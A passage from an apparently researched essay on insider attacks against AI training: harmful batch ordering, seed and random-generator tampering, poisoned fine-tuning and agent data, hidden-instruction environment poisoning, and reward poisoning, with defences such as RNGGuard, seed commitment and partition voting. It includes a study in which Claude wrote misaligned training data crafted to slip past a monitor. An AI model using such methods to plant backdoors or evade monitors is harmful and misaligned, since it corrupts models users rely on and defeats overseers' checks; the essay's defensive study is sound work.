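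Larger batches also favour the defender. The gradients of random batches of 4,096 sequences, the K2 flagship's batch size, vary about 11 times less than those of batches of 32. Shumailov and colleagues backdoored a small text classifier at several batch sizes. When the attacker had access to the model, the trigger worked 69% of the time at a batch size of 32, 36% at 64, and 5% at 128. However, they expect larger datasets to help the attacker, who has more genuine examples to choose from when imitating a gradient.

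Later work has done little to settle the question. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, placed 100 images at the front of a 60,000-image set of handwritten digits. They picked images that would push units in the network towards always outputting zero, after which those units may stop learning. Accuracy after five epochs was 95.04%, against 95.93% without the attack. This gap of 0.9 points is weak evidence, because each condition was run only once and 50 chosen images did less damage than 20. The network was also even simpler than those of 2021.

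No public experiment appears to have tried an order-only attack on a large language model. The nearest evidence comes from studies with other aims, including *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). It reports that when poisoned examples are packed more densely into each batch, the model needs more of them to learn the backdoor, and suggests that this is because learning takes a certain number of successive updates that include poison. Those examples had altered content, but the result shows that their arrangement affects how much a language model learns from them.

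The position of a passage in training also affects how well a model remembers it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) found that language models of up to a billion weights remember a passage best just after training on it, then gradually forget it. The effect was clearer in larger models, but weaker late in training, when the learning rate is low. An attacker might use this to strengthen the influence of genuine documents with a particular slant by moving them later, or to weaken the influence of others by moving them earlier. It is not known whether the shift would be large enough to matter. My guess is that destroying a large run through order alone is difficult, and that a small, deliberate bias is more plausible.

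### The random number generator as a target

Training software usually orders examples using a pseudorandom number generator, a program that expands a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so whoever sets the seed also determines the order of the examples and often the model's initial weights.

Tampering with random number generators has a history in cryptography. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) recount how the US National Security Agency pushed for a standard to include a generator called Dual EC, which the security company RSA then made the default in one of its products. Researchers had raised doubts about Dual EC by 2005, and documents leaked in 2013 confirmed a secret programme to weaken encryption standards.

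Machine learning software gets much less scrutiny on this point. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) surveyed 13 frameworks and libraries and found no common practice for choosing seeds. PyTorch normally takes its seed from the operating system, but uses the clock on 32-bit Windows. JAX, Google's framework for numerical computing, leaves the seed to the user. Keras, a widely used interface to several frameworks, defaults to a fixed string of text. Only two of the 13, both privacy libraries, offered a cryptographically secure generator, one whose output nobody can feasibly tell from true randomness. As far as the survey could establish, none of the frameworks ran a standard battery of statistical tests on its generators.

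Many teams publish their data-sampling seeds so that others can repeat the run. A guessable seed becomes a weakness when someone can still change the data after learning the order, because they can then prepare an example for a particular moment in training. An attacker with covert access can change the order more directly by changing the seed or the random number generator.

Prabhu and colleagues classify attacks by their target: the source of the seed, a library that the framework depends on, or the framework itself. In each case, the attacker can exploit an existing weakness or tamper with the software before it reaches the user. They judge that an attacker who controls the seed can harm a model's performance, privacy and fairness, and that one who controls a library or the framework can also plant backdoors and undermine robustness. Tampering with the framework gives the attacker the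 most power, because they can replace the sampling function outright, but it is also less covert. The alleged changes to PyTorch's shuffling at ByteDance would be an example of framework tampering.

### RNGGuard

Prabhu and colleagues built a defence called RNGGuard and tried it on PyTorch. RNGGuard scans the framework's source code for every function that relies on random numbers. When a training script starts, it replaces the core random functions in memory without changing the framework's files. Its static mode supplies a generator seeded from the operating system wherever the script has not provided one. Its dynamic mode runs statistical tests on the random numbers during training.

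For whole numbers, such as positions in a shuffle, the dynamic mode uses Pearson's chi-squared test. The test sorts the numbers into $k$ bins and compares the count in each bin, $O_i$, with the count expected from a fair generator, $E_i$:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{(O_i-E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

For continuous values, RNGGuard uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative distributions. Each test takes 100 values, and RNGGuard gives a warning if a fair generator would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Testing a shuffle of 50,000 images in groups of 100 takes 500 tests, so a fair generator would set off about five false alarms per epoch.

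One epoch of ordinary training on a small image task took 15 seconds without RNGGuard, 22 seconds in static mode and 132 seconds in dynamic mode. In a separate experiment with privacy-preserving training, which uses many more random numbers, the time rose from 55 seconds to 571. Running the tests alongside training reduced that to 374 seconds, and checking only every tenth sequence reduced it to 108. Preparing batches took up to 98% of the time in the ordinary runs. Training a large language model involves spending a far larger share of the time on the model's arithmetic, so the relative slowdown would probably be much smaller.

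RNGGuard's evaluation included one simulated attack on the training software, in which a function for setting initial weights returned values from the wrong distribution. RNGGuard detected the attack, but nobody has reported testing RNGGuard against a harmful batch order.

### Why an order can look random and still do harm

Passing a statistical test is weak evidence that a random number generator is sound. Dahiya and colleagues altered a common generator to corrupt a procedure that uses random noise to certify how much disturbance a classifier can withstand. One of their mildest alterations still made the procedure overstate this tolerance by up to 18 times. NIST's standard tests detected the alteration only when the sample exceeded about 100,000 bits, although the recommended minimum for the most sensitive of those tests is 100 bits.

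Batch order is also hard to check, because a test for uniformity uses only the numbers, while the harm comes from how the numbers relate to the examples. Suppose a dataset stores 50,000 images in no particular order, and an attacker sorts them from lowest loss to highest. Every image appears exactly once, and the list of image numbers still looks shuffled because an image's number has nothing to do with its loss. A chi-squared test would pass this list about as often as a randomly shuffled one, even though sorting by loss ruined the CIFAR-10 models.

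A defender who records the losses could catch that attack, because the losses would rise steadily through the epoch. The attacker can respond by generating many random shuffles and using the most harmful one. Every candidate comes from a properly working random generator, so the chosen shuffle will pass any test unrelated to the harm as often as any other random shuffle would.

An attacker who can only select among random shuffles has less power than one who can sort the batches. In a model with one weight, equal curvature in every batch, and normally distributed gradients, fully sorting an epoch of 1,563 batches moves the second-order term about 39 standard deviations from its average over random orders. Selecting the best of a million random shuffles moves it about 5. It is unknown whether this smaller shift would matter in a real network, but an attacker with lasting access could make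 a new selection every epoch.

Without tampering with the random number generator, an attacker can also alter the code in the storage system or the batch loader so that it receives a random list of positions but returns examples other than the ones requested. RNGGuard would then be testing numbers that no longer determine which examples the model is trained on.

### Committing to a public seed

A better check is whether the order matches one that nobody could have chosen. The developer first fixes the dataset and sampling rules and publishes a hash of them, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit changes. Later, a public source outside the developer's control issues a random value. The seed combines the two:

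$$s = H(C \,\|\, R)$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $C$ is the published fingerprint, $R$ is the later random value, and the bars mean that one follows the other. A public generator turns the seed into an order, and anyone with the examples' fingerprints can work out which ones belong in each batch.

The method comes from auditing. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) traces it through rules for selecting committee members, proposals for election audits, and NIST's randomness beacon, a public service that issues random values. In training, each commitment yields only one shuffle, so the attacker cannot try a million of them. This holds only if the developer cannot secretly abandon an unwelcome draw and commit again, so the public record has to include abandoned commitments.

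If the seed became public before the developer fixed the data, an attacker could still tailor an example to its place in the training order. Choi and colleagues prevent this by deriving the seed from the data. They hash every example, join the hashes, add a 32-bit number chosen by the developer, and hash the combined string. Changing one bit of one example then produces an unrelated order, so an attacker cannot predict which weights the model will have when it reaches a given example.

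The scheme was designed to stop a developer from inventing a false training history, and it is weaker against someone who wants a harmful order. The 32-bit number allows about 4.3 billion choices, and a trivial edit to the data gives 4.3 billion more. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) also takes its order from a hash of the committed data, so anyone who can edit the data first can influence the order in a similar way. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) instead takes the seed from the previous block of a blockchain, which the trainer cannot predict. For developers who want to keep the order confidential, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can hide which examples it selected and still prove that it followed the declared rule.

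Rollbacks and restarts make it harder to hold a real training run to a fixed order. If operators could pick a new seed after every rollback, the K2 flagship's 40 deeper rollbacks would have given them 40 more chances to choose the order. The developer therefore needs to declare in advance how the order continues after a restart. Even then, an attacker who can cause a crash can discard a stretch of training that didn't serve their aims. Reinforcement learning is harder still, and Choi and colleagues exclude it, because the developer cannot commit in advance to answers the model has not yet written. The developer could still commit to the order of the prompts and the rule for dropping groups of answers.

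A public seed determines what the order should have been, but someone still has to check that the run followed it. Choi and colleagues propose a test that takes little compute, but it can show only whether the model saw an example between the right pair of checkpoints. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart in their main experiment, so an attacker could rearrange the examples in between without failing the test. Detecting this requires recording each batch and re-running some of the steps, as Liu and Sharma (2026) do in *Training Witnesses* for language models of up to about 2 billion weights.

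## Poisoned examples written with inside knowledge

Reordering genuine examples gives an attacker only indirect control over what a model learns. Writing new examples gives more direct control. Outsiders can already do this by publishing text and hoping a developer collects it, but an attacker with inside access relies much less on luck.

Someone who had read K2's filtering code would know that one high classifier score was enough to put a web document in the top tier. An attacker who can add examples to the dataset after filtering also knows that they will be used. CM2's filters kept about one dialogue in ten, so an outsider whose poisoned examples passed at the same rate as ordinary data would have to plant about 2,500 to get 250 into training, while an insider adding them after filtering would need to plant only 250.

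The insider can also choose which training stage to poison. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pre-training corpora, and fine-tuning is followed by less training that might weaken the effect. The insider can then test the next checkpoint and, if the poison failed, rewrite the examples and try again.

### The Kearns–Li limit

Michael Kearns and Ming Li worked out how much damage a given fraction of bad examples can do in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1988). In their model, a learner tries to find an unknown rule that sorts inputs into two classes. Each training example is genuine with probability $1-\beta$. Otherwise, an adversary supplies any input with any label. They proved that, for practically any family of rules, no learner can guarantee an error rate below $\varepsilon$ unless

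$$\beta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

The proof takes two rules that agree everywhere except on one group of inputs, which makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of all cases. The adversary supplies a share $\beta$ of the examples, always choosing inputs from this group and giving them the wrong label. Genuine examples from the group appear with probability $(1-\beta)\varepsilon$ and carry the true label. When the two probabilities are equal, at $\beta = \varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, the learner sees both labels equally often in the group, and the data look the same whichever rule is true. The learner can then only guess, and a wrong guess gives an error rate of $\varepsilon$. An adversary who controls 1% of the examples can therefore force an error rate of about 1%, and one who controls 10% can force about 11%.

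This is a worst-case result. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the distribution of inputs and the state of the learning algorithm. The rules and the distribution are the least favourable for the learner. Few outsiders know nearly that much about a training run, but an insider who can read the data, code and checkpoints comes much closer.

The bound also concerns error averaged over ordinary inputs, so it is a poor guide to backdoors. A trigger may almost never occur in ordinary use, so a model can have excellent average accuracy and still misbehave whenever the attacker supplies the trigger. A fraction of poison too small to matter in the bound may be enough to create a backdoor.

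### A near-constant number of documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* measured how small the poisoned fraction of the training data can be. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's data. They also tried half and double the usual amount of data for the two smallest sizes, and ran every configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

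Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was intended to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The team measured this by the rise in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. A rise of 50 meant visibly broken text.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, and by the end of training it had raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in fine-tuning, where the team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

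The behaviours tested were very simple. In pre-training, the model had to learn to produce gibberish after a fixed phrase. A further experiment, on a model with 6.9 billion weights, replaced the gibberish with a switch from English to German. Neither response requires the model to judge when to act or whose interests to serve. The team left open whether more complex behaviours need more examples and whether a backdoor from pre-training survives realistic post-training. The near-constant count of poisoned examples is therefore good evidence about simple triggers in models of up to 13 billion weights, but weak evidence about secret loyalties.

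### Why screening examples one at a time can fail

A filter would easily spot documents that end in gibberish, but *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poison that is much harder to find. The researchers told a teacher model to love a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it answer the 52,000 prompts in Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, as concisely as possible. They then deleted any answer that matched one of about 100 word patterns connected with the target, or in which a judge model detected any favourable sentiment. The remaining answers look like short, ordinary replies.

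Other models fine-tuned on these answers still tended to name the target when asked for their favourite leader, country or religion. The table gives the share of GPT-4.1's answers that named the target when Google's Gemma-3 was the teacher. The filtering judge was given the target, the teacher and the method of attack.

| Target | 10% of examples removed at random | Filtered by informed judge | Every answer paraphrased |
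|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Models trained on clean data scored near zero. The judge removed between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, and filters based on word frequency did no better. The same kinds of filter removed every poisoned example from a conventional backdoor dataset. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations between wording and topics in pre-training, so a slight bias across thousands of answers can pass from one model to another. In that case, a single answer would contain almost no evidence of the attack. Open-ended prompts, which give the teacher more freedom in wording, transferred the preference better, but nobody has identified the features responsible.

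The attack needs a high percentage of poisoned examples. In most of the tests every example was poisoned, and success depended on the percentage rather than the number, so 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in 10,000. The attack therefore suits an insider or supplier who controls a whole fine-tuning dataset much better than someone posting on the web. The strength of the effect also varied unpredictably across 30 public figures, and naming a favourite is very different from acting on someone's behalf.

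In an inductive backdoor, the training examples contain neither the trigger nor the triggered behaviour, because the model infers both from a pattern. The generalisation this relies on can be surprisingly broad. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) recounts earlier experiments by Betley and colleagues, in which GPT-4.1 took on a general 19th-century persona after fine-tuning on outdated bird names. The effect was much weaker in open-weight models. Another persona needed only 90 poisoned examples. When the researchers mixed those with 3,000 ordinary examples, the persona appeared only with its trigger.

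Screening can work against this type of data if the defender knows the theme. Draganov and colleagues' informed judge removed all the poisoned examples from two of Betley's datasets, one that induces a Hitler persona and one about Israeli dishes. Their word-frequency filter caught all the poisoned examples in the first dataset but none in the second.

Attackers who can read a filter can also test poisoned examples against it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic had the company's model, Claude, write fine-tuning data that would teach a small research model misaligned behaviour without alerting a monitor much like Anthropic's production ones. Claude could test its drafts on the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

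The researchers deliberately favoured the attacker, and the monitor is only one of the company's defences, so we can't infer from the result how often such data would get through a full production pipeline. But covert access could also give a real attacker a copy of the monitor and plenty of retries.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

A defender who distrusts filters might fine-tune a test model on a suspicious dataset to check for a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues found that this can miss a backdoor too. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that contained a particular name. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists written without the instruction, in reply to prompts with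 other names or no name, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt contained the original name and never if it didn't.

Longer training does not explain the change. The same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, and 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%.

The proposed explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine the number task with the name, so the model can attribute the hidden trait to either one. It attributes the trait mainly to the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and ordinary conversation doesn't involve that task. The clean lists contain the task without the trait and so leave the name as the better explanation. In a simple regression model, the share of the trait that appears in conversation when the name is present is

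$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the model's resistance to linking the trait with the task and with the name, and $a$ is much smaller. With the illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples give $L$ of about 3% on their own and about 76% with 100,000 closely matched clean ones. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the pattern, so the close agreement with the measured 72% is not a test of the model.

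The effect was smaller for more harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on examples of a model gaming its grading criteria, each with a prompt that asked for that behaviour. When the fine-tuned model was given the same prompt with general questions, 6.7% of its answers were misaligned if it had trained only on those examples, and 15.7% were misaligned if 80% of the training set was clean. The rate before fine-tuning was 4.3%.

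The clean data generally have to resemble the poison. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instruction data removed the German effect entirely. The main language experiments used two small models and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. In most runs that trained all the weights, the German answers disappeared in later epochs, and they never appeared when plain SGD replaced AdamW. Nobody has tested the effect in pre-training. Still, an insider who knows what else will go into the mixture could write poison that resembles it, and a customer who tested the poisoned part alone might find nothing.

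The three sets of experiments differ on how much poison an attack needs. Success depends on the number of poisoned examples for the gibberish backdoor and on their percentage for Phantom Transfer, while the number lists need both enough poison and suitable clean data. The results probably differ because some examples carry a clearer signal than others. A trigger followed by gibberish is an unmistakable association that unrelated text does little to contradict, while a slight tilt in wording is a much weaker signal that ordinary answers can outweigh.

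### Training data for agents

Developers often train agents, models that act through tools or web browsers, on recordings of a stronger model doing similar tasks. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to exploit this process to plant a backdoor that made the agent send private information to an outside server.

| Entry point | What the attacker controls | Amount of poison | Malicious action when triggered |
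|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Some of the recordings | 100 tool-use examples (2.5%) | 97% |
| Base model | The weights the developer starts from | 25% to 50% of the data used to make the compromised model | Over 90% after clean fine-tuning |
| Environment | A tool or web page that the stronger model uses while being recorded | 5% of tool-use examples, 2.3% of web examples | 100% for tools, 92% for the web |

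Directly poisoned data had a sharp threshold. In the tool-use task, 40 examples produced no malicious actions, 80 produced them in 1% of cases, and 100 produced them in 97%. An insider can test a checkpoint and add more poisoned examples, instead of having to guess the threshold as an outsider would.

An attacker can poison the environment without access to the dataset. The attacker hides instructions in a tool's output or a web page, the stronger model follows them, and the developer records the result as a good demonstration. Before training on these recordings, the student already followed the same hidden instructions 17% of the time in the tool-use task and 41% on the web, so not all of the measured success came from the poisoned training. Training raised both rates greatly.

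Four screening models caught no more than 8% of the directly poisoned examples. One of them, AprielGuard, caught 69% of the poisoned web recordings with no false alarms. That would still have left more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned examples, which is above the 225 at which Boisvert and colleagues saw the direct attack begin to work on the web task.

Attackers without access can also give developers a reason to choose poisoned data. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), that reason is a better benchmark score. The attacker publishes a benchmark, or a training set said to improve results on an existing one, and includes backdoor examples in it. The poisoned data raised the benchmark score in all 30 combinations of three tasks, two small models and five ways of using the data, and the backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of triggered inputs. It still worked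 at least 90% of the time when the developer used another model to generate new examples from the poisoned test questions and then removed any new examples that were too similar to the originals.

For two of the tasks, Wu and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with one that had received no further training, and clean data for the same task might have raised the score as much. But a developer who sees the score rise may not test clean data for comparison. An insider could cite the gain to justify adding the dataset openly, and the records would show an ordinary engineering decision.

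### Provenance, clean training and voting

Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of which data a developer used and where they came from. Such records can expose an unexplained file and, once someone discovers an attack, help find other data from the same source. They are less useful when the source is legitimate. Recordings from a poisoned environment do come from the developer's own model, and a Phantom Transfer dataset does come from the named teacher. The record would also have to include the teacher's hidden instructions and the pages it visited. Nobody who can edit the dataset should be able to edit the record. None of the poisoning experiments described here measured how many attacks provenance records would stop.

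Later training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor over at least 1,700 further steps, at a rate that depended on how densely and how often the poisoned examples had appeared. The backdoor in Boisvert and colleagues' agents was much more persistent. It also survived three epochs of reinforcement learning on clean tasks, which raised the task success rate from 35% to 45% and left the attack's success rate at nearly 100%. The trigger never appeared in those tasks, so the rewards never penalized the model's response to it. An insider can also add the poisoned examples after the last round of clean training.

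Dividing the data can provide a mathematical guarantee. In deep partition aggregation, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi introduced in 2021, the defender uses a hash to assign each example to one of many groups, trains a separate model on each group, and takes a majority vote. An inserted example can affect only one model. At worst, that model's vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the leading answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, then $m$ poisoned examples cannot change the result as long as

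$$2m < n_1 - n_2$$

If the vote is 34 to 10, for example, an attacker can't change the answer by inserting 11 examples, however cleverly they are written. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images, but on CIFAR-10 against only nine.

The method would be extremely expensive for a large language model. A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents requires a lead of more than 500 votes, and therefore more than 500 separately trained models. Each model would be weaker because it trains on only a small fraction of the data, and weaker models agree less often, which reduces the lead. The guarantee also assumes that nobody has tampered with the defender's code for assigning examples and counting votes. An insider who can edit that code could put one poisoned example in every group.

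## What theory shows about false rewards in reinforcement learning

Someone who can write to the reward channel can change what a model is trained to do without touching its prompts, its answers or the training code. The theory of such attacks is mostly about learners much simpler than a language model, often ones that keep a table of estimates for a few states. It does not cover how rewards are produced from preference data and reward models. For these simplified settings, it gives exact results on what a learner can recover from false rewards and how much an attacker must change.

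### Corrupt reward processes

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, start from a Markov decision process, an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. They add a corruption function. In state $s$ the true reward is $\dot R(s)$, but the learner sees

$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

where $C_s$ can differ from state to state and can turn any true reward into any other. Their examples are mostly accidents, such as a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The same function also describes an attacker who edits the scores for chosen states. Random noise averages out over many observations, but this kind of corruption doesn't.

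They measure failure by regret, the true reward a learner loses compared with a policy that knew the true rewards from the start. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and any true reward function may occur with any corruption function. Their no-free-lunch theorem then holds for every policy $\pi$ over any number of steps:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi'} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi')$$

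Here $\mathrm{Reg}$ is the regret in the worst possible environment. Even the best learning method therefore has at least half the regret of the worst method.

The proof pairs each environment with a second one, in which the true reward of every state is $1-\dot R(s)$ instead of $\dot R(s)$. The second environment's corruption function produces the same observed rewards as the first's. The learner can't tell the two apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two environments add up to 1 at each step, so increasing one lowers the other by the same amount.

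Suppose a learner sees a reward of 1 in state A and 0 in state B, but can't tell whether these rewards are genuine or someone has swapped them. A learner that spends a share $p$ of its time in A loses $1-p$ per step if the rewards are genuine and $p$ if they are swapped. One of those losses is always at least ½, and the worst policy loses 1. Further training doesn't help, because the learner makes the same observations in both cases.

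Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the theorem allows observed rewards to have no connection with true ones. Their second negative result is more troubling. They assumed that only a few states could be corrupt, most states had a reasonable true reward, and the learner could move freely and stay in any state. A learner that reasoned correctly from those facts and tried to maximise true reward could still settle permanently in a corrupt state. In the worst case, its average loss per step was $1-1/n$, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, it would lose an average of 0.99 per step out of a possible 1.

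### Reports from other states

The learner fails because it observes a state's reward only while in that state, so it never receives evidence that an inflated reward is wrong. As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which a learner in one state can receive a report about the reward of another. For example, a human evaluator might review a recording of an earlier situation.

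Suppose there are two states, rewards are 0 or 1, and at most one state corrupts the reports the learner receives there. An ordinary learner sees 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, so the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If the learner instead receives reports about both states while in each one, and both sets of reports give 0 for the first state and 1 for the second, it can be certain that those are the true rewards. Any other rewards would require both states to be corrupt.

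If at most $q$ states are corrupt, the learner can establish a state's true reward from a report by a state known to be safe, or from a majority vote of reports from more than $2q$ states. With three corrupt states, seven reports are enough, because at least four are correct and agree. If one of these methods is available for every state and the learner can reach every state, its average regret per step falls towards zero.

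Decoupled feedback works well against a faulty sensor, which affects only what the learner observes in one place. Someone who can edit the log where all the reports arrive can falsify them consistently, and the no-free-lunch problem returns. For example, seven raters whose scores pass through one compromised script are effectively one source. Decoupled feedback helps against covert access only if the reports travel through separate systems and the attacker can't reach all of them.

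### The smallest change that works

A deliberate attacker usually wants a particular result and has reason to change as little as possible. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, build on earlier work that treats the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker chooses a target policy $\pi_\dagger$ and solves

$$\min_{\hat R}\ \lVert \hat R-\dot R\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat\rho(\pi_\dagger)\ \ge\ \hat\rho(\pi)+\varepsilon \ \text{ for every other fixed policy } \pi$$

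The quantity to minimise is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the rewards. The term $\hat\rho(\pi)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$ under the altered rewards, with later rewards discounted, and $\varepsilon$ is the margin by which the target policy must outperform the others.

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two actions with true rewards of 1 and 0.4, and an attacker wants the second to appear better by 0.1. The two rewards must move by a total of 0.7, which is the 0.6 gap plus the 0.1 margin. The sum of the squared changes is smallest when the two changes are equal, so an attacker minimizing that sum lowers the first reward by 0.35 to 0.65 and raises the second by 0.35 to 0.75.

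| What the learner does | Average reward it sees | Average reward it earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the second action | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Takes each action half the time | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Always takes the first action | 0.65 | 1.00 |

A naive learner takes the second action and earns 0.4. A learner that suspects this kind of attack and knows the margin can infer that the true rewards are $0.65+x$ and $0.75-x$ for some $x \ge 0$, because the smallest attack takes as much from one action as it adds to the other. These rewards always add up to 1.4, so choosing each action half the time earns 0.7 on average. Favouring the second action could earn much less than 0.7 if $x$ is large, and favouring the first would earn less than 0.7 if $x$ is zero.

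Banihashem and colleagues extend this reasoning to problems with many states. Their defence finds every possible true reward function that the smallest attack could have turned into the observed rewards, then chooses the policy whose lowest average reward across them is highest. That policy's true average reward is never lower than its average under the altered rewards. In the two-action example, the defence reduces the learner's loss from 0.6 to 0.3.

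Everitt and colleagues also found that when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, a learner may be safer if it picks at random among many states with high observed rewards instead of always seeking the highest. This randomness makes the learner less effective when its rewards are accurate, but it limits how much a false reward can distort its behavior.

The defence depends heavily on the attacker behaving as expected. If the attacker moves each reward another 0.05, for a margin of 0.2, the altered rewards become 0.6 and 0.8. A defender who allows for margins of up to 0.1 would take that gap as genuine and choose the second action. Banihashem and colleagues proved that underestimating the margin always removes the protection completely. Overestimating it can also reduce the reward. If nobody has attacked and the true rewards are 0.65 and 0.75, the equal mix earns 0.05 less than always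 choosing the second action.

In larger problems, the smallest attack leaves a recognisable pattern of ties, because the policies whose scores it had to lower all end up scoring exactly $\varepsilon$ below the target policy. The defence looks for those ties. In simulations, adding random noise to the rewards after the attack hid some of the ties and made the defence less effective, though still better than no defence. An attacker who knew about the defence could add such noise on purpose.

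### When small changes are not enough

Limiting how much anyone can alter a single reward may stop an attack even if the defender doesn't detect it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) worked out the limit for Q-learning in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*. A Q-learner keeps a table that estimates, for each state and action, the total reward from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. A reward $k$ steps away counts for $\gamma^k$ of its value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1.

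If no reward can change by more than $\Delta$, false rewards can shift an estimate in the long run by at most

$$\Delta(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

An attacker can push the better action down by that amount and the worse one up by the same amount. Let $g$ be the largest advantage that the attacker has to overcome in any state. The attacker can't enforce the whole target policy if

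$$\Delta < \frac{(1-\gamma)\,g}{2}$$

and can enforce it if $\Delta > (1+\gamma)\,g/2$. For the two-action choice, which has no later consequences, $\gamma$ is zero and both thresholds are 0.3. Holding every change below 0.3 would make the attack impossible.

The gap between the thresholds widens when actions have later consequences. At $\gamma=0.9$, the upper threshold is 19 times the lower one. In Zhang and colleagues' main example, the learner should move right along a chain of five states to reach a goal, but the attacker wants it to keep moving left into a wall. They proved that attacks had to fail below 0.0069 and could succeed above 0.132. Attacks also worked in simulation at 0.1, so exceeding the upper threshold is sufficient for success but not necessary.

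The lower threshold suggests giving good and bad actions very different rewards, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. But a limit on each reward change is useful only if the attacker can't remove the limit. With pass-or-fail scoring, changing one result moves the reward by 1, which is its full range.

### Why it helps to watch the learner

Zhang and colleagues also compared attackers who could see the learner's progress with those who couldn't. A non-adaptive attacker fixes a false reward for each state and action in advance, and the learner has to discover those rewards by exploring. If it explores by occasionally taking a random action, reaching a distant state can require a long run of random actions that happen to lead there, and the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states.

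An adaptive attacker reads the learner's current table and uses it to choose the false rewards. The attacker starts with the target state farthest from the starting point, rewards moves that lead there, and teaches the learner the chosen action. The attacker then turns to a nearer target without undoing what the learner has already learned. The learner no longer has to reach each target by luck. The time needed grows only polynomially with the number of states if there are few targets, the attacker can make large enough changes to the rewards, and the environment is reasonably easy to move around in, as a grid is.

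In the five-state chain, a non-adaptive attack limited to changes of 0.2 took about 9,430 steps to impose the target policy, while an adaptive attack with a limit of 1 took about 30. The larger limit explains some of that difference, but Zhang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of attack under the same limit of 2, on chains of up to 12 states. As the chains got longer, the time needed still grew roughly exponentially for non-adaptive attacks, but only in proportion to length for adaptive ones. With a limit of 0.1, adapting gave no advantage.

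These results are a good reason to protect checkpoints and training logs from being read as well as edited. But they may overstate what reading would reveal about a large neural network. A Q-table lists the learner's preference in every state, whereas an attacker who has a network's checkpoint must test the network to find its preferences.

### Attacks that become almost free

The smallest change to a reward function doesn't necessarily lead to the smallest total change during training. In the two-action example, the attacker altered both rewards by 0.35 and would have to keep doing so at every step. The attacker could instead leave the second reward at 0.4 and report 0.3 for the first. That change is larger, at 0.7, but is needed only when the learner tries the first action. If the learner does so 1,000 times in a million steps, the changes add up to 700, compared with 350,000 for the other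 attack.

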